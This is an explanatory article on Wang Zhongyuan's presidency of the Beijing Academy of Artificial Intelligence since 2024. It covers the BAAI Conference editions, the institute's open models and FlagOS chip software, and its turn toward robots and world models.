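# Wang Zhongyuan and the BAAI Conference since 2024

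## BAAI, its conference and Wang's appointment

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI; Zhiyuan in Chinese) is a non-profit research institute. Each June it hosts the BAAI Conference, a meeting of AI researchers and company heads. People in the industry call it the "AI Spring Festival Gala", after the variety show on Chinese television at Lunar New Year. Wang Zhongyuan, a computer scientist who came from the technology industry, became the institute's president in early 2024.

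The sixth, seventh and eighth conferences have taken place since then. Over those three years the main focus on stage moved from language models to robots, and then to world models, which predict how a situation will change. It is hard to tell how much of that shift was due to Wang, because BAAI also has a chairman with his own research interests and the backing of a city government, and the whole field was moving the same way.

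### A non-profit between the universities and the companies

BAAI was founded in November 2018. Jiang (2024), in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country’s adoption*, names the Beijing municipality and China's science and technology ministry as its backers and reports that Premier Li Qiang visited in March 2024. *王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下* (2026), an interview with Wang by 贝壳财经, the business desk of the Beijing News, describes BAAI as China's first "new-type R&D institution" for AI. This is a policy label for independent research bodies with freer funding and hiring than an ordinary state institute. Neither article gives the city's share of the budget.

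Wang told 贝壳财经 that BAAI in its early years was much like OpenAI, a non-profit run by its president under a board. OpenAI later turned commercial, while BAAI stayed a non-profit and let projects leave once they were ready to be developed by a company. He says its purpose is to do what universities can't do and companies don't want to do. Huang Tiejun, the chairman, described it the same way in a May 2025 interview summarised in Peking University Brain-inspired Lab's *Huang Tiejun* (2025), so the idea is not Wang's alone.

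The institute became known for its foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Its WuDao 1 of 2021 was China's first large language model, by Jiang's account, and came out more than a year before ChatGPT. BAAI also publishes many open models, whose trained weights (the numbers a network learns) anyone can download. Some BAAI releases also include both the training code and the data, but not all do. Much of its later work is multimodal, with one model handling several kinds of data, such as text, images and video. This work includes WuJie, the model family BAAI announced in June 2025 as WuDao's successor.

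BAAI is at least as well known for the people who left. Tang Jie founded Zhipu, Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot and Liu Zhiyuan co-founded ModelBest, which all make language models. Wang He founded the robot company Galbot. 贝壳财经 credits BAAI with incubating all four companies. In *专访智源研究院院长王仲远：VLA不会死，但世界模型是未来*, an interview for the technology outlet 36Kr, 邱 (2026) writes only that the four founders did related research at BAAI, which is the safer claim.

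Either way, Wang inherited them. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) reports that the chief executives of Zhipu, Moonshot and ModelBest appeared on stage at his first conference as president, and lists Galbot among the institute's industry partners.

Wang is more enthusiastic about the departures than Huang, who called incubating companies a by-product. Wang speaks of a "Zhiyuan model" in which the companies bring new research money back to the institute and remain close partners. He told 贝壳财经 that the most important thing he had learned in the job was to let go of the idea that talented people must stay. He also admitted that BAAI has limited resources, which makes his attitude practical as well as generous.

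### From Microsoft Research Asia to the presidency

The fullest outline of Wang's career is labindex's directory entry *Wang Zhongyuan (王仲远)*. According to the entry, he earned three computer science degrees from Renmin University of China and started his career at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing. As a research scientist at Facebook, he built a service for entity linking, which matches names in a text to the people or things they refer to. As a senior director at Meituan, a delivery and local-services company, he built Meituan Brain, a large database of linked facts about food and entertainment. From 2020 to 2024 he was a technical vice-president at the short-video company Kuaishou, where he oversaw five departments.

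Wang himself told 贝壳财经 that he spent more than six years at Microsoft Research Asia after graduating, and the paper describes him as a vice-president at a large internet company in 2023. The Facebook and Meituan posts are less well supported; the source for them is labindex.

labindex dates Wang's appointment to February 2024 and lists him as Huang's successor. Its entry gets the first character of WuJie's Chinese name wrong, but press coverage is consistent with the date. The 贝壳财经 article gives the year as 2024, and its reporter's question to Wang places the move at the start of that year. He was head of the institute by 14 June, when Jiang photographed him speaking at the conference. "Early 2024" is therefore safe. February is likely, but no BAAI statement confirms it.

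The job titles of the other senior people are also consistent with a reshuffle around that time. The China Development Research Foundation's (中国发展研究基金会) record of a March 2024 policy forum, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会（主题发言二）* (2024), lists Zhang Hongjiang as BAAI's founder and founding chairman. In the same month, Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) listed him as chair of the institute's academic advisory committee. Huang was chairman by June, but it is unclear exactly when he took over.

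Wang left a vice-presidency at a big company for a non-profit at the height of the language-model boom. When he explained the move to 贝壳财经, he began with a lesson on AI that he gave to third-graders in 2023, just after the release of GPT-4. He showed them that it could write their essays and solve their maths problems, and a girl stood up and asked what they should still learn if AI could do everything. Wang said the question went straight to his heart. ChatGPT had already led him to think that artificial general intelligence might be four or five years away, rather than 40 or 50. He wanted to go back to research, partly to work at the frontier and partly to help make sure the technology did good. He gave this account about three and a half years after the lesson, so it may be tidier than what happened.

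This career includes no work on robots. Wang told 贝壳财经 that his fields were language processing, knowledge graphs and multimodal work. In *专访智源王仲远：世界模型正在加速AI进入物理世界，这是历史性的转折点* (2026), he told the business news site Jiemian (界面新闻) that his background was in computer vision. That background would make the institute's emphasis on images and video natural for him, but it would not explain the turn to robots.

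If Wang started in February 2024, his first conference came about four months later, and the research results he presented there covered a year in which he had mostly worked elsewhere. The 2025 conference was the first held after he had been president for a full year.

### The editions side by side

Ideally, a comparison of the official programmes would use the 2023 edition as the baseline from before Wang, but that year's forum list is missing and only descriptions are available. The National Business Daily (每日经济新闻) recalled in *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) that the 2023 main forum featured mostly overseas academics and leading Chinese researchers, and that most of the topics were basic technology. 董 (2026), in *对话智源王仲远：视频生成不等于世界模型*, reports more than a thousand people in the hall for one video talk.

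The closest firm count is from a year earlier, when the Beijing Municipal Government's *2022 BAAI Conference to Be Convened on May 31* (2022) announced 26 special forums over three days.

Coverage of the later editions is good for the openings but weak otherwise. The main source for 2025 is the city's own page, Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). The sources for 2026 are a BAAI press release carried by Barchart (2026) and a closing report from the news site Huanqiu (环球网), *2026智源大会闭幕,全景展现AI从数字世界迈向物理世界* (2026). Two outside bodies provide details of individual sessions. One is LF AI & Data (2024), the Linux Foundation's AI group, which had its own forum in 2024. The other is the organisers of PyTorch Day China, a developer meeting whose schedule page, *Running Large Models on Any AI Chip* (2025), directed people to the BAAI Conference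 site to register.

| Edition | Dates and venue | Declared themes | Forums | Attendance | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 May–2 June; venue not found | Pressing academic problems; turning research into products | 26; titles not found | About 200 experts announced; audience not found | Beijing Municipal Government |
| 2023 | June; venue not found | Not found | Number and titles not found | Over 1,000 at one talk; total not found | 董 |
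| 2024 (sixth) | 14–15 June; Beijing, venue not found | "Global Vision, Ideas in Collision, Leading Cutting-Edge Innovations" | Total not found; one for the Linux Foundation's AI group | Over 200 experts; audience not found | Synced; LF AI & Data |
| 2025 (seventh) | Opened 6 June, sessions on 7 June; Exhibition Center, Zhongguancun demonstration zone | Basic theory, applications, industrial innovation, sustainable development of AI | Total not found; one on AI agents; PyTorch Day China | Not found; fewer sign-ups than in 2026 | Beijing Daily; PyTorch Day China; 环球网; 每日经济新闻 |
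| 2026 (eighth) | 12–13 June; Zhongguancun International Innovation Center | World models and AI agents | Total not found; three on agents, three on embodied AI and world models, one on AI-native education, one on AI and neuroscience | Over 10,000 on site, over 5 million online | 环球网; Barchart; 每日经济新闻 |

These figures can't be used to calculate what share of the programme a subject took up in any year, because there are no totals after 2022. The number of forums on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, can still be compared from year to year. It rose from one in 2025 to three in 2026, 环球网 reported. The education forum and the full-day forum on neuroscience were also new in 2026.

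Sources differ on whether the audience figure of 10,000 counts attendees or sign-ups. BAAI's release, written for the opening day of the two-day event, already gives more than 10,000 "on-site participants". 每日经济新闻 reported that 10,000 people had signed up to attend in person, and Wang was comparing sign-ups when he said the conference had outgrown the previous year's. At the close, 环球网 reported attendance above 10,000. All these numbers probably come from BAAI.

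BAAI advertised 200 experts in 2022, more than 200 in 2024, and more than 200 scholars in 2026, when it counted company heads and young scientists separately. These are round promotional figures, but they don't suggest that the number of experts grew much while sign-ups were rising. *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), from the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), still described the event as an academic gathering for AI insiders, even with a five-figure crowd.

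### Who sets the agenda

On the opening day in 2024, Huang presided and Wang delivered the yearly report on the institute's research, according to Synced. BAAI's release for 2026 describes the same roles. In 2024 Huang also moderated a conversation between Kai-Fu Lee, the investor and chief of 01.AI, and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, while Wang debated the path to general AI with the heads of four language-model companies. Three of the four companies had ties to BAAI. The institute's former researchers are evidently one source of speakers, and one of them, Liu Zhiyuan of ModelBest, sat on the opening panel in 2026.

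It is much less clear who picks the forums and speakers. Neither Synced's account of 2024 nor BAAI's release for 2026 names a programme committee. Wang has described how the institute settles its research directions. He told 界面新闻 that its leading researchers meet at least twice a year to discuss where AI is heading, that they also take in experts' opinions through the conference, and that there have been fierce arguments. He said the aim is for BAAI to form its own view of the world and not let outside crazes disturb its rhythm.

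If that is right, BAAI uses the opening to announce what its researchers have chosen to work on, and what the guests say influences what they choose next. It also means that a group chooses the research Wang reports each June, at least by his account.

When 每日经济新闻 asked why the star guests at the opening keep changing, Wang said the conference is more of a platform that reflects the times, and that each change follows a shift in what the industry cares about. But BAAI also shapes the discussion, since it chooses the guests. In 2026 it built its opening report around its own classification of world models, and Wang said he hoped to stop people misusing the term.

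Outsiders can shape individual sessions. In 2024, BAAI gave the Linux Foundation's AI group a dedicated forum. Hin Yang, a director at the foundation's Asia-Pacific arm, helped plan and host it, according to LF AI & Data. PyTorch Day China, which shared the conference's registration page in 2025, looks like a similar arrangement. Both events concerned open-source software, an area where BAAI wants allies abroad.

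Huang, the chairman, may have influenced the choice of a neuroscience forum in 2026. The forum is closer to his subjects than to anything in Wang's career, though no document shows that he asked for it. He gave the closing address, and much of it, according to 环球网's summary, dealt with brain-inspired work: a camera chip modelled on the primate retina, a digital worm with a simulated nervous system and the question of how structure gives rise to function.

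The city's role in the conference was most visible in 2025, when Yin Yong, the mayor of Beijing and deputy secretary of its Communist Party committee, spoke at the opening. The municipal government's secretary general also attended. According to Beijing Daily's summary of the speech, Yin promised stronger and longer-term support, more effort to attract talent, and benchmark projects to bring AI into a wide range of industries. Nothing in the summary suggests that officials choose the sessions.

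In his interview the month before, Huang linked BAAI's ambitions to Beijing's standing as an international centre of science and technology, and called the institute the "first stop" for AI talent in the city. The mayor's speech matched the institute's plans most closely on open source. Yin wanted companies to develop open model architectures, called for open general-purpose datasets, and said Beijing should become a global centre for sharing them.

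## Open models and shared software

BAAI was publishing models and datasets well before the mayor asked for them. At the June 2024 conference it announced new language models, new datasets and version 2.0 of FlagOpen, its collection of open tools. It called most of this open source, but what people could download varied a lot.

### How open the 2024 releases were

Bunny, a family of small multimodal models for devices with limited computing power, was the most open. Synced reported that BAAI had published the models' weights, training code and training data.

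BAAI built the three Tele-FLM language models with China Telecom's AI institute. They have 52 billion, 102 billion and one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. For the smallest, the team published the weights, the training settings and a record of how the model's errors fell during training. *Tele-FLM Technical Report* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) also describes the mix of training data, but does not list the data itself as released. The team's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, CofeAI's *Tele-FLM*, gives the licence as Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. In June the trillion-parameter version had been promised but not released. Its weights later appeared under the same licence on CofeAI's *Tele-FLM-1T* page, probably that summer.

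BAAI's BGE models, which help software search documents, were already widely used. One of the main versions, *BAAI/bge-m3*, has a permissive MIT licence and public training data, according to its entry on MTEB, a leaderboard for such models.

BAAI presented Emu3, a multimodal model that can interpret and generate images and video, in June 2024 but did not release it then. It promised to release the model gradually, after safety evaluations and more training. By August 2026 BAAI's Hugging Face page had collections for Emu3 and its successor, Emu3.5, so the institute had published something by then. The page gives no release dates, licence terms or safety results, so it is unclear how long the evaluation took or whether BAAI held anything back because of it.

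| Release | Available in June 2024 | Missing, or published later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | Weights, training code, training data | – | Synced |
| Tele-FLM-52B | Weights, training settings, error curves | Training data not listed as released | Li and colleagues; Synced |
| Tele-FLM-102B | No release announced | – | Synced |
| Tele-FLM-1T | Nothing yet | Weights, probably in mid-2024 | Synced; CofeAI |
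| InfinityInstruct | 3 million training examples | Tens of millions promised | Synced |
| IndustryCorpus | 3.4 terabytes of text on 18 industries | 30 industries planned | Synced |
| Emu3 | Nothing yet | On Hugging Face by August 2026 | Synced; BAAI |

### Growing a model to a trillion parameters

The Tele-FLM team built its largest model by enlarging a smaller one twice, as Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) explain in *52B to 1T*. They first trained a 52-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion tokens, the word fragments a language model reads. They then enlarged it to 102 billion parameters and trained it on 300 billion more tokens. Finally, they enlarged it to just over a trillion parameters and trained it on another 15.7 billion tokens.

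The main difficulty in enlarging a network is preserving what it has learned. The team multiplied the output of each new part by a "mask" that started at zero, so the bigger network initially produced exactly the same outputs as the smaller one. They then gradually raised the mask to one over a set number of training steps. The parameters added to widen the network started as small random numbers, while each added layer started as a copy of a neighbour. The team preferred to copy layers that changed their input least, and copied no layer more than twice.

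This saves computing because a small model needs less computation per token, and most of the tokens go through the small model. BAAI said the whole series took four months on 112 servers with Nvidia A800 chips. Li and colleagues' technical report gives eight chips per server, which makes 896 chips. If every chip ran around the clock for four 30-day months, or 2,880 hours, the total would be about 2.6 million GPU-hours, so that figure is an upper limit.

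BAAI also said it had used only 9% of the "industry-standard computational resources", in Synced's words. Synced doesn't define that standard, but it can't be an ordinary large model of the time. Li, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FLM-101B*, a paper on the predecessor, put Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at 1.72 million GPU-hours. The likeliest baseline is a trillion-parameter model trained from scratch on all 2.3 trillion tokens. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and by that measure the three stages together used about 6% of what the hypothetical model would need, which is close to BAAI's 9%.

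Even so, the saving matters only if the trillion-parameter model is as good as one trained from scratch would be, and nobody knows whether it is. It was trained on less than 1% of the tokens at its full size. Li and colleagues say they lacked the resources to make that comparison, or even to run a full set of benchmarks on the model. They did show that a network can grow this much and keep learning.

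Wang and Huang both co-wrote the two 2024 papers, but neither co-wrote the 2023 paper. Wang inherited the method from that earlier paper, which used it to grow a model from 16 billion to 101 billion parameters.

### Search models and training data

BGE is a family of embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It is less spectacular than a trillion-parameter model but far more widely used. A company can run all its documents through BGE once and store the results. When someone asks a question, the software converts the question the same way and looks for the closest matches.

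A second kind of model, a reranker, then processes the question together with each candidate document and scores how well they match. This is slower but more accurate. On its *bge-base-en-v1.5* page, BAAI suggests using the embedding model to find the best 100 documents and the reranker to cut them to three. A language model can then answer from those and rely less on what it learned in training, which should reduce invented answers. LangChain, a toolkit for building such applications, has its own instructions for using BGE.

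The two datasets were for people training their own models. IndustryCorpus is general text sorted by industry, with 80% accuracy according to BAAI. Two-thirds of the text is English. InfinityInstruct pairs requests with good answers to teach a trained model to follow instructions. BAAI expected tens of millions of these examples to bring a model to GPT-4's level in conversation.

The Tele-FLM team's own results cast some doubt on that. They collected a million examples, found that training on all of them made their model worse, and got their best results with 30,000. The resulting chatbot scored 91% as high as an earlier version of GPT-4 on a Chinese benchmark, but only 65% as high on the maths questions. Li and colleagues concluded that a small set is enough for routine language tasks, but maths and reasoning may need much more.

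### One model, many chips

FlagOpen 2.0 brought together models, data, algorithms, evaluation tools and system software. BAAI wanted it to be the "Linux of the large model era". The system software, FlagOS, has become the most important part.

It addresses a problem that US export controls have made worse. Most AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and the controls limit which Nvidia chips Chinese buyers can get. China has many chipmakers, but their chips need different software. A model consists of thousands of basic calculations called operators, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Without shared software, each chipmaker has to write and maintain its own version of every operator and adapt each new model to its chips.

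FlagOS replaces much of that work with common layers. According to its documentation, the FlagGems library contains operators written in Triton, an open programming language that isn't tied to one chipmaker. A compiler, FlagTree, translates them into instructions for each chip. FlagCX passes data between chips, including those from different makers, and FlagScale manages the training and everyday use of models. Plug-ins connect these layers to popular programs such as vLLM, so developers can keep using them.

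In June 2024, FlagOS supported eight types of chip, and FlagGems had 66 of the 127 operators that common models needed. BAAI expected to have the rest by the end of the year. It also reported that training across mixed chips reached more than 85% of the theoretical maximum speed.

By November 2025, FlagOS's GitHub page had a public compiler alongside the operator library, but only 757 people had starred the library, a small following for such an ambitious project. The first stable version of FlagScale came out in March 2026, according to FlagOS's *FlagScale* page.

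BAAI presented FlagOS 2.0 in March 2026, and CCTV's *China-AI Open-source System/Release* (2026) counted 23 institutions among its developers. 环球网's *智源研究院携众智 FlagOS 亮相中关村论坛* (2026) reported complete training runs on chips from six Chinese makers. When DeepSeek released its V4 models, BAAI adapted the smaller one to chips from at least eight makers, including Nvidia. 环球网's *智源 FlagOS 完成 DeepSeek V4 多芯片适配* describes this as a complete break from CUDA's operators but gives the coverage as 90% to 100%, so some gaps remained. In August, 钛媒体's *阿里巴巴开源Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B，众智FlagOS社区同步完成多芯片适配* reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8 ran through FlagOS on chips from nine makers on the day of its release.

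Version 2.2 followed on 30 September. 中华网's *智源众智FlagOS 2.2让前沿模型与多元算力协同演进* (2026) counts 1,454 operators, up from 564 in the previous version. The total now covers nine libraries and includes scientific computing, so it isn't directly comparable with the 127 of 2024. Part of the increase came from a BAAI AI tool, which generated 765 operators in one quarter. Of these, 416 passed accuracy tests on at least five Chinese chips and ran at 80% or more of the speed of the makers' own versions. The software also doubled the output of an older Huawei chip, the Ascend 910B, on one recent model, which matters to buyers who can't easily replace old hardware. These figures come from BAAI's side, and because they compare chips with their own earlier performance, they don't show how close Chinese chips are to Nvidia's.

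Lin Yonghua, BAAI's chief engineer, started FlagOS. She told the business news site 财经网 in October 2026 that a chipmaker can connect to the main AI programs with one or two engineers in two to three weeks, and that the software covers 21 chipmakers. She said the main obstacle now is that many Chinese developers are used to CUDA and don't know that an alternative exists.

To help with that, Beijing's science commission has proposed funding at least 14 projects that build on FlagOS, listed in *2026年度“中央引导地方”及“新一代信息通信技术创新”专项众智FlagOS加速计划方向拟立项课题公示清单*. Several robot firms, ModelBest and a China Telecom AI company would carry them out. BAAI is also looking for users abroad. In October 2026 it trained nearly 50 university teachers from more than 30 countries, with the African Union's research council as a partner, according to 中华网's *30多国高校教师齐聚 智源研究院众智FlagOS全球AI开放计算师资发展计划第二期开班* (2026).

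### What the download figures count

In June 2024, BAAI put its total downloads at 47.55 million. Jiang described these as downloads of large language models and compared them with 1.2 million for Meta's Llama 3. The comparison is misleading because BAAI's figure covered everything it had published, on all sites, while Meta's covered only Hugging Face downloads of one model family that was about two months old. Many of BAAI's downloads were also of BGE, which is not a language model in the usual sense. Its most popular version is small enough to run on a laptop.

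Comparing whole organisations is fairer. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (Bourdois, 2025) ranked Meta second and BAAI eleventh in October 2025. BAAI was the most downloaded Chinese organisation, one place ahead of Alibaba, mainly because of BGE. The article's percentages imply about 800 million downloads for BAAI.

By June 2026 BAAI claimed, in the press release on Barchart, more than one billion downloads across more than 200 models. The claim is plausible. The counts on BAAI's *BGE* page added up to about 74 million in spring 2026, and Hugging Face normally shows downloads for the past month. Eight months at that rate would have taken the total well past a billion.

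The same page shows that five models made up almost 90% of BGE's downloads, led by a small English model with 22.6 million. The series dates from August 2023, and BAAI last updated all five models between February and early July 2024. So the billion downloads mostly reflect work that was finished or nearly finished when Wang arrived. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same model many times.

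### Why publish, and who leads now

Wang's reasons for openness have to be inferred from several sources. In his 2024 keynote, as Jiang quoted it, he spoke of BAAI's contributions to technologies that "propelled the whole industry's development". This emphasis on usefulness fits the purpose he later described for the institute. Synced also reports the institute's argument that a neutral non-profit is well placed to build infrastructure for everyone. The argument is strongest for FlagOS, because rival chipmakers are more likely to share software that none of them owns. It is weaker for language models, which many companies now publish themselves.

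In 2024 BAAI could still present itself as a leading Chinese publisher of open models of every kind. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* calls the release a turning point for Chinese open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese open language models overtook American ones in adoption in summer 2025, and names Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek among the leaders.

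Alibaba has since passed BAAI in downloads too. It reported more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, according to Fortune (2026), about three times the all-time total BAAI had claimed two months earlier. BAAI is now strongest in the search models that retrieve documents for language models and the software that runs language models on Chinese chips.

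## From language models to robots and world models

When Wang presented BAAI's new language models in June 2024, he also explained why the institute would move on from them. According to Synced's summary of the talk, he said that language models could understand and reason, and that developers were building multimodal systems by connecting other kinds of data to them. He found this useful but didn't think it would ever let AI understand the physical world. He instead wanted "natively multimodal" models, single networks that learn from text, images and video together and can produce all three.

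In the rest of his road map, a natively multimodal model would develop into a world model that could predict the effects of actions. Large models would also move into machines as embodied AI, which perceives and acts through a physical body. Wang told China Electronics News (中国电子报), in *人形机器人攻关是生态工程* (2024), that the body could be a robot arm, a wheeled or legged machine, or a humanoid. Finally, the models would help scientists discover the laws of the microscopic world.

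Yann LeCun, the French computer scientist and Turing Award winner, proposed world models in a video talk to the conference in June 2023, before Wang joined. According to 董, LeCun said language models were a dead end because they couldn't plan, reason or understand the physical world. World models would learn as babies do, by watching and interacting. BAAI adopted that goal in 2024 and already had its own Emu series to build on. Wang previewed the third generation of Emu that June.

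### Emu3: pictures as tokens

A language model learns by next-token prediction. It estimates how likely each possible next token in a sequence is, and training adjusts its parameters to make the correct one more likely. *Emu3* (Xinlong Wang, Xiaosong Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to pictures.

The team first built a tokenizer, a program that turns an image of 512 by 512 pixels into 4,096 tokens, roughly one for each 8-by-8-pixel patch. It picks each token from a fixed set of 32,768. In a video, one token covers the same patch over four frames. The team then combined text and images in a single sequence containing a caption, a note of the image's size, and the image's tokens. In some examples the caption came last, so that the model also learned to describe images.

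A single network with 8 billion parameters learned to predict these sequences. A picture has far more tokens than its caption, so the team counted errors on picture tokens at half weight to stop them dominating the training. To generate a picture, Emu3 takes a caption and predicts the picture's tokens one after another, and a decoder turns them into pixels. The network can handle 131,072 tokens at once. At 4,096 tokens for every four frames, that is 128 frames, or just over five seconds of video, which probably explains why Emu3 makes five-second clips. It can also continue an existing video, and the team used it to extend two-second clips by eight seconds.

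Most image and video generators of the time used diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually removes it. Emu3 was competitive with them. It scored higher than SDXL, a leading open model, and about the same as DALL-E 3 on pictures made from 100 prompts, each rated by three people. On the video benchmark VBench, Emu3 came fifth of 14 models with 81.0, while the top model scored 82.3. It also beat LLaVA-1.6, a popular open model for answering questions about images, on average over twelve tests. Emu3 was much better at reading text in images but worse on university-level questions.

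These results come from separately tuned versions of the network, one for making pictures and one for answering questions. The paper therefore shows that one training method can do both jobs, but not that one finished model does both this well.

BAAI released Emu3 on 21 October 2024, according to Xinhua's *Chinese developer launches multimodal model unifying video, image, text* (2024). *Nature* published a paper on it in January 2026, according to 董, or in February, according to Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun*. Huang said in that interview that the researchers had also trained a version to control a robot. On CALVIN, a test of long chains of tasks, this version did as well as models designed for robotics. He took this as evidence that next-token prediction works for any kind of data, including actions.

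The successor followed in October 2025. *Emu3.5* (2025) describes a model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, mostly from the frames and transcripts of internet videos. BAAI called it a world model that predicts the "next state", but still trained it with next-token prediction.

### From separate robot skills to WuJie

BAAI showed several separate robot systems in June 2024. One grasped objects of many shapes, including transparent and shiny ones, with a success rate above 95% in real-world experiments. Synced doesn't give the number of attempts or objects, so it is hard to judge how demanding the experiments were. Open6DOR followed instructions about where to put an object and which way to turn it. SAGE handled objects with moving parts and made a new plan when an attempt failed.

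NaVid is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a type of model that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. It steered a robot using video from a single camera, without a map or depth sensor. BAAI trained it on synthetic data and reported that it then worked in real indoor and outdoor settings.

A year later BAAI had a common name for its work in the physical world. "Jie" in WuJie stands for the boundary between the virtual and the real, which BAAI wanted to break through, according to GMT8 Press' *Intelligence Source releases the "Wujie" series of large models* (2025). The family had four models:

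- Emu3;
- Brainμ, a foundation model for brain science;
- RoboBrain 2.0, a planning model for robots;
- OpenComplex2, which predicts the structure of proteins, DNA, RNA and other molecules atom by atom.

Wang had already announced half of the family, Emu3 and OpenComplex2, at the 2024 conference. The biggest change was in robotics, where BAAI had moved from single skills to planning whole tasks. It launched RoboBrain 2.0 together with RoboOS 2.0, software for coordinating several robots.

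### How RoboBrain plans and RoboOS coordinates

RoboBrain turns an instruction into a list of steps for a robot, written in plain text. It also takes in camera images or video and a "scene graph", a structured list of the objects in the room, their locations and the type of robot present. If someone asks the robot to put an apple on the nearest table, in line with the leftmost cup, the steps might be to go to the table, grasp the apple, find the right spot and put it down. The model can also mark points, boxes or paths in the camera image. It doesn't move the robot's joints itself, but other software turns these marks into movement.

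BAAI built RoboBrain 2.0 on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, which connects a vision encoder to a language model (*RoboBrain 2.0 Technical Report*, 2025). Wang had said in 2024 that this design would not be enough. BAAI's own natively multimodal model, Emu3, was available, but the robot team used the established approach.

Tan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *RoboOS*, explain how the first version of the coordination software works. RoboBrain runs in the cloud, while each robot keeps a library of skills such as grasping and navigation. A shared memory records where objects are, what the robots have done, and each robot's condition, including its battery level. The software handles a request in four steps:

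1. RoboBrain uses the shared memory to divide the request into subtasks and work out which depend on others.
2. A scheduler assigns them to robots. Independent subtasks run at the same time, and the rest wait.
3. A software agent for each subtask chooses skills and reacts to failure. If a robot can't find an egg in the kitchen, the agent can infer that it may be in the fridge and send the robot there.
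4. The robots report what has changed, and the system updates the memory.

In one demonstration, a humanoid, a two-armed robot and a single arm, each from a different manufacturer, worked together to deliver an apple and a knife. This is possible because planning is separate from skills, so RoboBrain only needs information about what each robot can do.

### Was RoboBrain the "most powerful"?

At the launch, Wang described RoboBrain 2.0 as the world's most powerful open-source AI model for robotics, according to The Express Tribune's *Beijing launches AI ‘RoboBrain’ to power next generation of humanoid robots* (2025). The newspaper also reported that the model was 17% faster and 74% more accurate than the version from three months earlier, but did not specify the tasks.

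The technical report provides a better check. BAAI tested versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on twelve benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

| Benchmark | RoboBrain 7B | RoboBrain 32B | Best model from outside BAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 84.0 | 83.6 | o4-mini, 83.6 |
| CV-Bench | 85.8 | 83.9 | o4-mini, 85.2 |
| EmbSpatial | 76.3 | 78.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 78.7 |
| RoboSpatial | 54.2 | 72.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 59.9 |
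| RefSpatial-Bench | 32.5 | 54.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 38.2 |
| SAT | 75.3 | 86.7 | o4-mini, 82.0 |
| VSI-Bench | 36.1 | 42.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.8 |
| Where2Place | 63.6 | 73.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 42.4 |
| ShareRobot (which part to use) | 28.1 | 35.3 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 23.8 |
| Multi-robot planning | 81.5 | 80.3 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 74.7 |
| EgoPlan2 | 33.2 | 57.2 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, 56.3 |
| RoboBench (planning) | 72.2 | 68.3 | Claude Sonnet 4, 70.2 |

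The larger model had the best score on six benchmarks and the smaller one on four, while Google's Gemini models won the other two. The smaller model also beat all three open robotics models of similar size on every benchmark. Wang's claim was therefore reasonable in mid-2025 for open models that plan robot tasks.

But BAAI ran the tests itself, and the ShareRobot and multi-robot benchmarks came from its own earlier papers. The multi-robot test uses supermarkets, restaurants and homes, the three settings for which BAAI had generated training examples. The gains over Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model were also uneven. RoboBrain was far better at pointing to the right place for an object, scoring 73.6 against 22.5 on Where2Place, but only one point better at planning everyday activities on EgoPlan2.

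The benchmarks also measure answers about images and plans. They don't show how often a physical robot completes its task, so they can't support a claim about robotics as a whole.

### From the next token to the next physical state

In June 2026 Wang told 界面新闻 that BAAI no longer did any pure language-model research. He said it had completed that work two years earlier and left it to companies. Since then it had focused on multimodal models, and world models were next.

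His reason was that robots had turned out to be harder than expected. Existing models could do one job in one place, such as sorting parcels in a particular warehouse, but coped badly with anything new. BAAI set up a world-model project at the start of 2026 with people from its multimodal and robot teams and some new recruits. One of them, Chen Boyuan, became head of a research centre at 22, while still an undergraduate. Wang told Dong that they decided to go ahead almost immediately after one of the young researchers drew the design on a whiteboard over a boxed lunch.

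The project aims to replace next-token prediction with what Wang calls next-physical-state prediction. In the interview with 邱, he gives the example of a bottle of water about to fall. People see at once whether the cap is on and expect different results. A capped bottle may roll away, but an open one will spill water on the floor, so catching it upright matters much more.

A language model estimates the probability of the next token given the tokens so far. The kind of world model Wang wants would estimate the next state of a scene from its present state and an action. The state would have to include the cap, even if the cap takes up only a few pixels. A robot could then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one.

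Wang said such a model must follow physical laws, link actions to their consequences, stay consistent over long periods and work for many different tasks. To test consistency, he suggested pointing the camera away from a clock and back, then checking that the hands have moved by the right amount. Video generators don't have to meet these conditions. Wang said they can show pigs flying, and that a robot with that kind of brain might think it was Iron Man.

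BAAI announced two models on this basis in June 2026. Physis-v0.1 is meant to be a general world model for robotics, industry, simulation and science, and BAAI described it as the first in the world, according to CGTN (2026). Wang showed 董 and other reporters early results with realistic refraction of light and a clock that kept the right time. He said the model was numbered 0.1 because it was at a very early stage. It was still in training at the launch.

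RoboBrain Orca is the robot version. It is meant to produce reasoning, a visual prediction and an action together, whereas RoboBrain 2.0 passes its plan to other software. BAAI trained Orca on a large amount of first-person video and interaction data, and wants to use it in warehouses and hotels. The press accounts of Physis and Orca describe demonstrations and planned uses but give no success rates, so neither has an equivalent of RoboBrain's benchmark table.

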